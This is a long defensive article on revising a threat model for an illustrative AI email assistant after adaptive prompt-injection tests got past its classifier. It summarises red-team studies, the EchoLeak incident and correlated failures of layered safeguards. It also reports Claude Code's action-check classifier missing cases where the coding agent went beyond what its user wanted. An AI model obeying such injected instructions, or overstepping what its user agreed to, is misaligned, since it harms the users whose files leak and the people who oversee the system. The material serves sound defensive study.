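Research from 2026 confirms that static tests overstate how well defences work, but the size of the gap varies a lot. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on two small models and averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, the average rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 points. These gaps may be too large, because the static attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40, which the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable.

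*AutoDojo* (2026) found smaller absolute changes for a defence called DRIFT. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate on all three models tested, but the highest rate was still only 9.0%. In the same study, static attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded just 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so any defence tested against them on that model would have looked excellent. A static trial therefore needs a comparison run without the defence to show that the defence had any effect.

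Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training models to resist attack. It found that, on one model, the method that did better in static tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0%.

Some newer defences have resisted attacks better. He et al. trained models to check whether each action serves the user's request, and each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar system from researchers at the same three universities. Fewer than 0.5% of off-the-shelf attacks on it succeeded, but attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of 40 hard cases. The results are encouraging,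 but the developers tested their own defences, and 4 successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 23%.

With gaps this uneven, a team cannot take a static result and apply a standard discount. It has to run the adaptive test.

### Whether strong attackers are realistic

A reasonable objection to studies like that of Nasr and colleagues is that few real attackers have large computing budgets and unlimited tries. There is some evidence for this. Google and the security firm Forcepoint both found malicious injections on public websites but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). However, Google saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and scans of websites cannot detect targeted emails. Dziemian and colleagues say that their participants knew more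 than a typical attacker would. They describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume an attacker who knows the system and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the defence rather than one attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. If a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence within a day, they do not count it as secure in this sense.

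Their data contain another answer to the objection. Where the search attack succeeded, the median number of tries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and model, which is far from unlimited. The attack received feedback on each try that an outsider might lack, but someone who wants to attack a commercial email assistant can often open an account and practise on it.

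The reply is convincing advice for people who design defences, but it is less helpful to a team deciding whether to release a product, since the risk also depends on who is likely to attack the product and how hard they will try. The team can address both concerns by stating the attacker's effort in the claim. An attack that needed 800 tries and the classifier's scores would not refute A-01, which allows neither. But if an attack succeeds within A-01's limits, nobody can dismiss the attacker as unrealistic, because the team chose those limits before the test. If the team also worries about better-funded attackers, it can write a second claim that covers them, which will probably have a lower strength rating.

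### What the counts support

The original trial, with no misses in 300 attempts, was just large enough to support "at most 1%" for static attacks. The "rule of three" gives the same answer. When a test produces no misses, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is about three divided by the number of attempts.

The adaptive test had 14 misses in 200, or 7%. A standard method, which *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, also uses, takes as the ends of the interval the two values of *p* that solve

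(observed rate − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

Here it gives an interval of about 4% to 11%, all of it above the claimed 1%. The team should base its decision on the first 100 messages, because it agreed to that test in advance. If testers can keep going until they have enough misses, they will eventually "refute" a true claim. The six misses in the first 100 messages are enough to refute this one. The team can use all 200 messages to estimate the miss rate.

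The pooled miss rate for the two tests, 2.8% (14 misses in 500 attempts), describes no attacker, because it depends on how many easy attempts the team happened to mix with the hard ones. By running another 1,000 static attacks with no misses, the team could lower the pooled rate to 0.9% and appear to meet its claim without changing the classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that a success rate estimates an underlying quantity, which is defined partly by the attacker. They liken ignoring this to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in another. The email team's two results can both be correct, because the classifier stops nearly all known injections but misses about 7% of those that somebody has reworked to get past it.

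### Repeated tries

If tries were independent, a 7% miss rate would give a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of at least one miss in ten tries, compared with about 10% at the claimed rate. At 7%, the chance over fifty tries would be 97%.

Real tries are not independent. The formula understates the danger from an attacker who learns from failures and, after finding a message that works, can send it to thousands of users of the same classifier. It overstates the danger if the attacker instead sends ten near-copies of a message that the classifier recognises, because the later copies add almost no chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes an extreme case in which 100 supposed attempts used identical text against a model with its randomness switched off. The 2026 paper recommends counting the distinct responses that a set of attempts produces. Counting distinct messages would be a similar check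 for a classifier, although automated attack tools can produce thousands of rewordings of one trick.

Differences between targets also matter, because for a given average success rate they always lower the chance that repeated tries will break a randomly chosen target. Suppose that half of all users have settings under which 14% of messages get through, and the other half have settings under which none do. The average is still 7%, but ten tries at a random user now succeed 39% of the time instead of 52%, and fifty tries succeed about 50% of the time instead of 97%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) works this out for a common statistical model of such variation, in which the share of unbroken targets falls as a power of the number of tries, much more slowly than the simple formula implies.

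The email assistant's team can avoid much of this difficulty by counting series instead of messages. *Cortex* likewise treats a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial. All 14 misses fall in six of the twenty series, because the tester usually got several messages through after finding a wording that worked. If the misses were independent, about ten series would contain at least one. Six in twenty is 30%, with an interval of about 15% to 52%. The interval is wide because there are only twenty series. The series are also not fully independent, because the tester carried lessons from one to the next. But the interval still lies above the 10% that the claim implied, and counting series directly estimates how often an attacker with ten messages reaches the assistant, which is what the team wants to know.

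A reader can make these checks only if the report contains enough detail. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says reports should include the success rate per attempt and over all attempts, some control on how different the attempts were, confidence intervals, and the rule for what happens after an early success.

### Tests with no successes

Suppose the tester had got nothing past the classifier in 200 messages. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%, so even this result would not have been enough to support "at most 1%", especially if many of the messages were similar.

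A test can also fail to refute a claim without giving it much support. A-01 survives if fewer than four of the first 100 messages get through, but a classifier that misses 4% of messages, four times the claimed rate, would survive that test about 43% of the time. The team chose the threshold to avoid rejecting a good classifier by bad luck, so a fairly bad one can also pass. Three misses in 100 should therefore leave the claim undecided.

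A clean result may also mean that the attack was broken. The *RAISED* developers tried an automated adaptive attack against their defence, but the attack software received no signal to help it tell better attempts from worse ones, so they declined to report the runs as evidence of robustness. The usual check is to run the same attack against an unprotected system or a weak defence. If it fails there too, its failure against the real defence is little evidence of robustness.

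A clean result can be strong evidence if the attack is known to work and was tried many times. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but in 15,000 attacks it got no secrets past a check in ordinary application code. If those attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.02%. However, the attacks were not independent and all came from one system, so the result is strong evidence about that attacker and weaker evidence about a person with a new idea. Nasr and colleagues make the more general point that failing to break a defence in testing does not prove the defence is robust.

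### Where the fault lies

A-01 is refuted, but the team does not yet know whether it has a small bug or a defence that cannot do its job. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation. For a single defence, it is useful to separate four kinds of fault:

- **Configuration:** The defence could have stopped the attack with other settings. For example, somebody may have set the classifier's blocking threshold too high.
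- **Implementation:** The software does not do what its designers intended, perhaps because it skips some messages when it is busy.
- **Coverage:** The attack is of a kind that the defence was never meant to stop.
- **Principle:** The defence works as intended on the kind of attack it was meant to stop, and a capable attacker still gets through.

The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) gives an example of a coverage fault. Researchers misled AI agents by falsifying facts that the agents relied on, such as who had written a message. The planted text contained no new instructions, so defences that scan for hidden instructions had nothing to detect. An attack like this would not count as a miss under A-01, which covers only hidden instructions. The threat model would instead need another threat, and probably another defence.

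The team now goes through its 14 misses. Two were very long messages that the mail software had shortened before passing them to the classifier, while the assistant read them in full. This is an implementation fault that counts against a different assumption, that the classifier sees the same text as the assistant. Both messages were in the second hundred, so the result refuting A-01 still stands. Without them there are 12 misses in 200, or 6%.

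The classifier read those 12 in full and scored them as safe. The team replays them with a stricter threshold to see whether the configuration is at fault. The classifier now blocks seven, but also blocks 3% of ordinary mail, which users would not tolerate for long. The tester then gets another day to attack the stricter settings and soon finds new wordings that work. Replaying the old attacks would not have revealed this, because the team made the fix with those attacks in mind.

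The evidence therefore points to a fault of principle. He and colleagues explain that such faults are common in filters because a filter judges whether a text resembles an injection, but the attacker writes the text and can change its wording while keeping its purpose. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the messages that got past filters were not obviously harmful, so a filter could not block them without also blocking more legitimate mail. PIGuard, the filter that resisted them best, already had this problem. With it in place, an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

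Calling this a fault of principle is still a judgement. A better classifier might lower the miss rate, and one tester's success on one extra day is limited evidence about every possible setting. But the team has no version of the classifier that meets the claim, and the threat model has to describe the current classifier.

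## Rewriting the threat model after a downgrade

The adaptive test refuted A-01, the claim that the email assistant's classifier misses at most 1% of attempts. Changing that entry takes a minute. Most of the work is in finding the other judgements in the threat model that relied on it, and redoing them:

1. Save the evidence.
2. Lower the defence's rating.
3. Follow the links from the assumption to every dependent threat.
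4. Reopen those threats.
5. Look for other assumptions that rest on the same basis.
6. Recalculate the residual risk.
7. Set interim limits on the system.
8. Have the owner sign the revised model.

This order suits a system that nobody uses yet. If the assistant already reads customers' mail, the team should set interim limits as soon as it has saved the evidence, because the other steps can take days.

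### Safety cases and defeaters

Operators of railways and nuclear reactors have long had to make similar revisions to their safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. They must update a safety case when its evidence or surroundings change. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* divides this work into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers recognise a challenge to the safety case, mark the evidence, requirement or background assumption it affects, and trace which claims depend on that item. In the recovery phase, they choose a repair and work down from the highest damaged claim until evidence supports every claim again.

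In one worked example, a reactor's control computer must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the code puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and tests measure 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool, so they can no longer rely on the 2.7-second figure. The tests still support the five-second claim with time to spare. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, which rests on the tests alone, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool.

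The email assistant's team has no such second line of evidence. It excluded T-07, "a stranger's email causes private files to be sent out", based only on the classifier.

Safety engineers call a stated reason why a claim may fail a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters systematically and documenting them as an essential part of the safety case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, and the email assistant has one of each:

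- **Rebutting:** a reason why the claim may be false. Six of the first 100 adaptive messages got past the classifier.
- **Undermining:** a reason to distrust the evidence. The original trial used only static attacks.
- **Undercutting:** a flaw in the reasoning from premises to conclusion. The team went from a 1% miss rate to excluding T-07 without allowing for repeated tries.

The defeaters need different repairs. A better classifier might deal with the rebutting defeater, but the team would still be wrong to exclude T-07 because of that classifier.

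### Saving the evidence and lowering the rating

The team first copies the tester's log, the 14 successful messages and the scoring script to a place where nobody will edit them. It also records the versions and settings of the classifier, the mail software and the assistant's underlying model. The messages are working attacks, so only people who need them should have access.

If a supplier runs the model, the team should log which version produced each response. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested one version of a model for 112 batches of test cases, but another version processed 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field naming the model used.

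The team then writes up the defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard card with fields for the defeater's source, date and version, the claims it affects, the risk that remains and its current status. They drew the fields from 46 papers and tried the card on two very different systems, but they have not yet studied whether it helps other teams. They also found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which doesn't explain how the failure happens. So the email team's card should explain that a tester disguised instructions as routine steps in the user's task and reworded them after each failure.

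Next comes the downgrade itself. The new claim is that an outsider who rewords messages gets about 7% of them to the assistant, with a 95% interval of 4% to 11%, and reaches it at least once in 30% of ten-message series. The clean result on 300 known injections stays in the record beside it. (All figures for the email assistant remain illustrative.)

### Following the links and reopening threats

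A-01 lists one dependent threat, T-07. The team changes T-07's status from "excluded" to "open" and asks what else relied on that exclusion. It finds that the developers had decided to let the assistant search the user's whole file store because they believed no stranger could steer it. This is the "ripple effect" that Kelly and McDermid warn about, in which one change to a safety case requires many others.

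An "open" threat is one whose exclusion has lost its support, which does not mean that the attack works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar distinction in the Assurance 2.0 method, where a defeater may show that a claim is false or only that it has lost its support. In the second case, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. The test showed that A-01 is false, which removes the support for excluding T-07. It did not show that a stranger can obtain files, since the model or the user might still stop the attack.

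Drawing the attack as a path helps. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) do this for a healthcare assistant, using trees that attach each defence to the step it makes harder. They recalculate the whole path when a defence changes. For T-07 to succeed, an email must get past the classifier, the model must obey the email, and the user must approve the outgoing message. Any other threat whose path goes through the classifier also needs review.

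This search finds T-11, "a stranger's email makes the assistant misreport another message". The team had ranked T-11 low because of the classifier but had never linked it to A-01. The attack needs no outgoing message, so the user's approval does not protect against it.

Tracing dependencies also turns up entries that do not need to change. Kelly and McDermid's rules deliberately mark everything that a change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reasons for each "no-impact" decision, because a wrong decision can hide the full consequences of a change. For example, the team might write that the threat of a user denying that they gave an approval is unaffected, because ordinary software logs each click whether or not the classifier works.

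The method can only follow dependencies that somebody has recorded, and Kelly and McDermid say that software support is vital for all but trivially simple cases. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a later literature review, found that existing methods mark more items than a change affects, and that companies still did the work by hand. For a small threat model, the extra checking is reasonable, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out and a missed threat may remain hidden for years.

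### Finding unrecorded links by experiment

A team can also look for missing links by switching off defences in a test copy of the system to see which attacks then work. Maiorano (2026) applied this idea in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, using four small test servers that imitate an AI application. The first had no defences, the second had only a filter that refuses suspicious phrases, and the third had only usage limits. The fourth had both the filter and the limits, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removes credentials and personal data. An automated scanner then sent 17 kinds of attack to each server and counted the signs of a vulnerability.

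| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal filter accounts for the zeros against jailbreaks and leaked instructions in its column. But the column for usage limits is misleading, because those limits cannot detect a jailbreak or a request for secrets. They produced zeros because the server accepted only five requests per second and cut the scanner off before it could finish. Maiorano points out that a company might later raise such a limit for heavy users and unknowingly bring back an information leak, because nobody had linked the limit to that threat.

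Maiorano then tested the refusal filter with a larger set of attacks and with paraphrases of them written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5% of the paraphrased ones. For attempts to extract the developer's instructions, the block rate fell from 25% to 0%. The low rates on the originals are at least as important as the drop, because the same filter had left no jailbreak findings in the 17-attack test. So a table of which defence covers which threat may be accurate only for the attacks used to produce it.

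These percentages are weak evidence about real products. The servers mostly returned fixed responses, and only an additional fifth server had a real language model behind the filter. The larger set had 60 attacks, eight of which tried to extract instructions. One model wrote all the paraphrases, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 by hand to see whether they kept their purpose. The refusal filter was a list of eight text patterns, much cruder than the email assistant's classifier.

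The email team can still use the method by switching off the classifier in a test account, rerunning an attack for each threat in the model, and seeing which attacks now succeed. It should send the messages slowly enough that no rate limit interferes. In an early run, Maiorano's usage limits appeared to block at least 98% of attacks, but when he slowed the requests, the limits blocked none.

### Other assumptions on the same basis

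The links from A-01 lead to the threats that relied on the classifier, but not to other assumptions that may be wrong for the same reason.

Browser developers faced this problem with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that can let a program read memory it should not be able to reach. They had assumed that a browser could keep data from different websites apart within a single process. *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome, instead assumed that active web content could "read any and all data in the address space" of its process. It also said that the same problem might affect any program that runs code from more than one source and tries to keep it apart within one address space. This description helped people outside browser development recognise the same mistake in their own systems.

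The email team can do the same by stating its mistake in general terms: "We trusted a defence against an adaptive attacker because it had passed a fixed list of attacks." It then searches its assumptions for anything with the same kind of evidence, the same component or the same supplier, and finds two:

- A scanner for shared documents uses the same classifier. The team had recorded it separately because the documents arrive by a different route.
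- The model's developers trained it to resist injections from the same public collection that the team used in its trial. A message unlike anything in that collection might get past both defences.

The team marks both assumptions as doubtful because it can no longer rely on them without checking, though it has not shown that either is false. The trained resistance matters most because it is one of the two remaining defences against T-07.

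### Recalculating the residual risk

Suppose the team had justified excluding T-07 with a quick calculation. It took the 1% miss rate from A-01 and guessed that the model would obey 10% of hidden instructions and that users would approve 20% of the resulting requests. That gives 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or one success in 5,000 attempts. With the classifier's measured miss rate of 7%, the estimate rises to about one in 714.

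Multiplying the failure rates is only correct if the defences fail independently, so that an email that fools the classifier is no more likely than any other injection to fool the model or the user. This is hard to believe, because the tester reworded these emails until they looked like ordinary business, and they may look ordinary to the model and the user too.

The team can check part of this by sending the 14 successful messages to the assistant in a test account, ten times each. The assistant obeys in 84 of the 140 runs, or 60%, which brings the estimate to 1 in 119. Nobody has measured how users react to these requests, but they might approve 90% of them if each one looks like a routine step in a task they had asked for. That would bring the estimate to 1 in 26.

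| Figures used | Classifier fails | Model fails | User approves | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Classifier corrected | 7% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 714 |
| Model's rate for emails that passed the classifier | 7% | 60% | 20% | 1 in 119 |
| User's rate for the requests that follow | 7% | 60% | 90% | 1 in 26 |

The wrong figure for the classifier made the risk look 7 times smaller than it was, and the assumption of independence made it look another 27 times smaller. If the team had corrected only the model's and user's figures and left the classifier at 1%, it would have got 1 in 185. That is closer to the final answer than the 1 in 714 from correcting only the classifier.

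The 10% guess for the model could have been right on average. If the model would obey 60% of the messages that pass the classifier and about 6% of those that the classifier blocks, it would obey 10% overall. The mistake was to apply this average to the messages that reach the model, which are the most convincing ones.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two defences that face the same input:

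joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between failures, which is zero if they are independent. The classifier's 7%, the model's 10% and their joint rate of 4.2% imply a correlation of about 0.46. Even this seemingly moderate correlation makes joint failure six times as common as it would be if the failures were independent. When both defences rarely fail, the product of their failure rates is tiny, and the correlation term can easily exceed it.

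A team that knows nothing about how its defences' failures are correlated can still put an upper limit on how often they all fail together. They cannot all fail more often than the most reliable one does, so the limit for the email assistant is 7%.

The estimate of 1 in 26 is rough. The 14 messages came from one tester, and many use the same wording. The classifier's interval of 4% to 11% alone puts the estimate anywhere from about 1 in 46 to 1 in 17. The 90% figure for the user's approval is a guess. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence in a safety case, but thought the attempt could improve the case. It helps here because the team can see from the calculation that it knows least about the user's approval.

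The estimate also covers only one email. In the test, 30% of ten-message series reached the assistant. If each of those series gave the attacker only one chance against the model and the user, about 16% of attackers (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90) would succeed. The user's approval cannot stop T-11, so if the model is equally easy to fool for that purpose, the chance per email would be 7% × 60%, or about 1 in 24.

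### How often layered defences fail together

The email assistant's 60% and 90% are invented, and real defences may not depend on each other this strongly. There has been little measurement of this dependence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Yang measured how often defences that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect miss the same actions. He ran 560 actions that should have been blocked, such as deleting a production database, past four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed text rules. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. The fixed rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of these two judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their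 misses were independent.

Defences of different kinds seem to overlap less in their failures than two language models do. Choosing models from different companies did not clearly help, since their failures overlapped about as much as those of models from the same company. The email assistant's classifier and underlying model are both machine-learning systems that judge text, so the team should not expect them to fail independently.

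Yang found no correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but his data were too imprecise to establish independence. On another team's set of cases, the failures of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. His study also did not include attacks adapted to the defences, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

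Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks, against seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older open model. One safeguard, a separate classifier, blocked so much that it hid the effect of the rest, so they also tested the other six without it. When they attacked each of the six separately, 47.3% of harmful requests got past every one, which suggested that the combination would let through the same share. When they attacked the six together, 57.3% got through. The best single safeguard had let through 64.7%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

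Some of the overlap probably comes from the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards and found that success on each request had a correlation of about 0.62 between the two runs, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Yang could not settle how much of his judges' overlap came from shared difficulty, and his estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. For a threat model, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause. The email team can't use either study's numbers, because the systems and attacks were different, but the studies do give it good reason to measure the later defences on attacks that have already got past the earlier ones.

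### Interim limits and the owner's signature

While the team looks for a lasting repair, it has to decide what the assistant may do. For a damaged safety argument, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the requirement could be weaker, whether the system could operate under narrower conditions, and whether the team could find more evidence. No stronger evidence is available for a refuted claim, and few customers would accept a weaker promise about their private files. Narrowing the operating conditions is usually the quickest option.

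As interim measures against Spectre, the makers of the major browsers made timers less precise and changed how their browsers compiled web code, which made attacks less likely to succeed (Google, 2018). Google considered approaches such as Site Isolation more effective, because they are meant to keep data worth stealing out of the process that runs an attacker's code.

The team stops the email assistant from sending email to anyone outside the user's organisation. This closes the most direct route in T-07, though it does not improve the classifier. The team gives the limit an end date and links it to T-07, so that anyone who wants to lift it can see which threat it reduces. Without that link, the team would repeat the problem with Maiorano's usage limits.

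A repair can also cause new damage, so Kelly and McDermid assess each repair in the same way as the original challenge. If the team had used the classifier's stricter threshold as its interim limit, the classifier would have quarantined 3% of ordinary mail. Users might then have started retrieving messages from quarantine and pasting them into the assistant, bypassing the classifier.

Finally, the product's security lead, who owns A-01, signs the revised model. Barrett and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0, someone must explicitly assess and accept the risk from any remaining doubts. The signature should therefore cover the estimate of 1 in 26, the fact that the user's figure is a guess, the interim limit and its end date. If the security lead lacks the authority to keep the product running at that risk, whoever has it must also sign.

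### The old and new text

The revised entries might look like this:

| Part of the model | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (A-01) | Misses at most 1% of attempts by an outsider who can reword messages | Refuted. Misses about 7% of such attempts (interval 4% to 11%); missed none of 300 known injections |
| Stolen files (T-07) | Excluded because of A-01 | Open. About 1 success in 26 emails before interim limits, if users approve 90% of requests |
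| False reports of messages (T-11) | Low; no assumption listed | Open. Depends on A-01 and trained resistance; user approval does not apply |
| Trained resistance | One-line entry; not tested | Load-bearing. Obeyed 60% of runs with emails that had passed the classifier |
| User approval | One-line entry; not tested | Load-bearing. Not tested on convincing requests |
| Shared-document scanner | Stops hidden instructions in files | Doubtful. Uses the same classifier; adaptive test needed |
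| Dependence between defences | Not mentioned | Failures overlap. Do not multiply average failure rates |
| Interim limit | None | No sending outside the organisation until 15 January 2027; linked to T-07 |
| Accepted by | Nobody | Security lead, 4 December 2026 |

Only the first row describes what the tester set out to measure. The other changes follow from the links, the shared basis and the new calculation.

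### Correcting too little or too much

Gohar and colleagues warn that without a clear scope, people may either ignore a failure or generalise it too far. Teams revising a threat model can make both mistakes.

The first mistake is to change only the threat that the tester attacked. Teams are tempted to do this because the test report describes one attack, and they can close the ticket once they have dealt with it. The email team would correct T-07 but leave T-11 ranked low and keep trusting the document scanner. It might also correct the classifier's rate but stop at 1 in 714, which still understates the risk by a factor of 27. The defeater's card helps prevent this if it lists everything the failure affects, including assumptions the team has only begun to doubt.

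The opposite mistake is to decide that every AI-based defence is worthless because one failed. In the test, the classifier still stopped 93% of messages from someone who spent a week trying to beat it. If the team removed it, those messages would reach the model, along with every known injection that careless attackers copy from public lists.

Imperfect defences can be worth combining. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found that the individual defences that relied on a model all suffered leaks with a severity of at least 0.9, where 1 means full disclosure. When such defences were layered, some secrets still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks had a severity of only 0.10. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate classifier cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%. It let through 19% of another kind, so its rating should depend on the attacker,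 but it was clearly useful against both.

A defence that contains no AI can also be unreliable. Yang's fixed rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the kinds of cases their developers had worked on, and 53% in a set about cloud systems that the default rules did not cover.

When the possible harm is severe, it still makes sense to ask what would happen if the classifier stopped nothing. The team can answer this with a separate calculation that sets the classifier's failure rate to 100%. The threat model should keep the measured 7%, so that the team can tell from a later test whether the classifier has got better or worse.

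## Choosing what to rely on instead

According to the email assistant's revised threat model, about one malicious email in 26 could get private files sent to a stranger, and only a temporary ban on outside mail prevents this. (All figures for the email assistant are illustrative.) The ban ends on 15 January, so the team has to find something better. It has five options, each requiring a different statement in the threat model. It can repair the classifier, add another defence, limit the damage that an injected instruction can do, remove one of the assistant's capabilities, or accept the risk.

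| Choice | Main cost to users | What the entry for stolen files (T-07) would say |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the classifier | More ordinary mail blocked | "Less likely. The classifier now misses a smaller, measured share of adaptive attempts" |
| Add another defence | Delay and more false alarms | "Less likely. Both defences together miss a measured share of adaptive attempts" |
| Limit the damage | Extra steps for some legitimate requests | "The injection may succeed, but software stops files from going to unlisted addresses" |
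| Remove a capability | A feature disappears | "Cannot happen by email while the assistant cannot send mail" |
| Accept the risk | None at first, but users bear any harm | "Open at about 1 in 26. Accepted by a named person until a stated date" |

Repairing or adding a defence affects how often an attack succeeds, while limiting the damage or removing a capability affects what a successful attack can achieve. The team originally mistook a defence that made successful attacks rarer for one that made them impossible, and could easily make the same mistake with several of these choices.

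### Repairing the defence

Some repairs are obviously right, such as making sure the classifier sees every message in full. The flaw in the classifier's basic approach is harder to address.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested a fix for an AI research assistant that searches documents and the web and then writes a report. Text planted in the search results could make the assistant add unrelated links or phrases, including phishing links. The researchers changed the model's standing instructions for the final step to tell it not to include such material. They ran 21 attacks for each threat, five times each. The new instructions cut the average risk score by about half, but for every threat they retested, an attack still fully succeeded at least once. They didn't measure whether the assistant became less useful.

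If the email team halved its classifier's miss rate, the estimate for T-07 would fall from 1 in 26 to about 1 in 53. That reduction would be useful, but mainly against attackers who give up early. An attacker who made fifty independent tries would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one message past the classifier, compared with 97% before.

Microsoft's experience with EchoLeak shows how long a repair can take. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a user's data by sending one email, with no click from the user. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, the attack got past three safeguards:

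- A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- A rule limited the web addresses from which the user's software could load images, but one permitted Microsoft service would pass a request on to an outside server.

The security firm Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Aim's co-founder told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The repair took about five months, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Its changes reportedly removed certain links and images from incoming outside content and added an option to stop Copilot from using outside mail in some situations. Reddy and Gujral point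 out that this option makes Copilot less useful, because Copilot may ignore relevant information.

The repair closed the reported route, but researchers found others. In June 2026, eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* described a different chain of flaws that could leak Copilot users' data after one click, again using trusted Microsoft addresses. The Copilot flaws that Cato disclosed came later, in December. A threat model that listed the threat as fixed after EchoLeak would have been wrong, because the repair stopped only one attack.

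### Adding another defence

When no single defence is good enough, adding another can help. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, written by a security lead for Fitbit's AI health coach, recommends a second language model that screens untrusted input before the main model reads it. The author acknowledges that the extra check slows the system down and suggests using a small, fast model, such as one from Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually got past a Protect AI filter, so the email team should expect only modest protection from it against a determined attacker.

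Similar defences tend to miss the same attacks, so a check that uses different information is a more promising addition than a second classifier for incoming text. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A classifier reviews each risky action before it happens. It receives the user's request and the proposed action, but none of the web pages or files that the assistant has read, so instructions injected there can't influence it directly. A similar check for the email assistant could compare the user's request with the proposed recipient and attachments, without reading the stranger's email.

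The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Usually it correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic could have reduced the misses by using only the classifier's first, more cautious stage, but that stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

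Ghosh and colleagues advise against putting a defence at every possible point of attack, because this is expensive, slows the system and can give a false sense of security. They would place defences around the components that testing has shown to be weakest.

### Relying on the user's approval

The estimate of 1 in 26 includes a guess that users would approve 90% of convincing requests. The best published evidence suggests that guess was about right.

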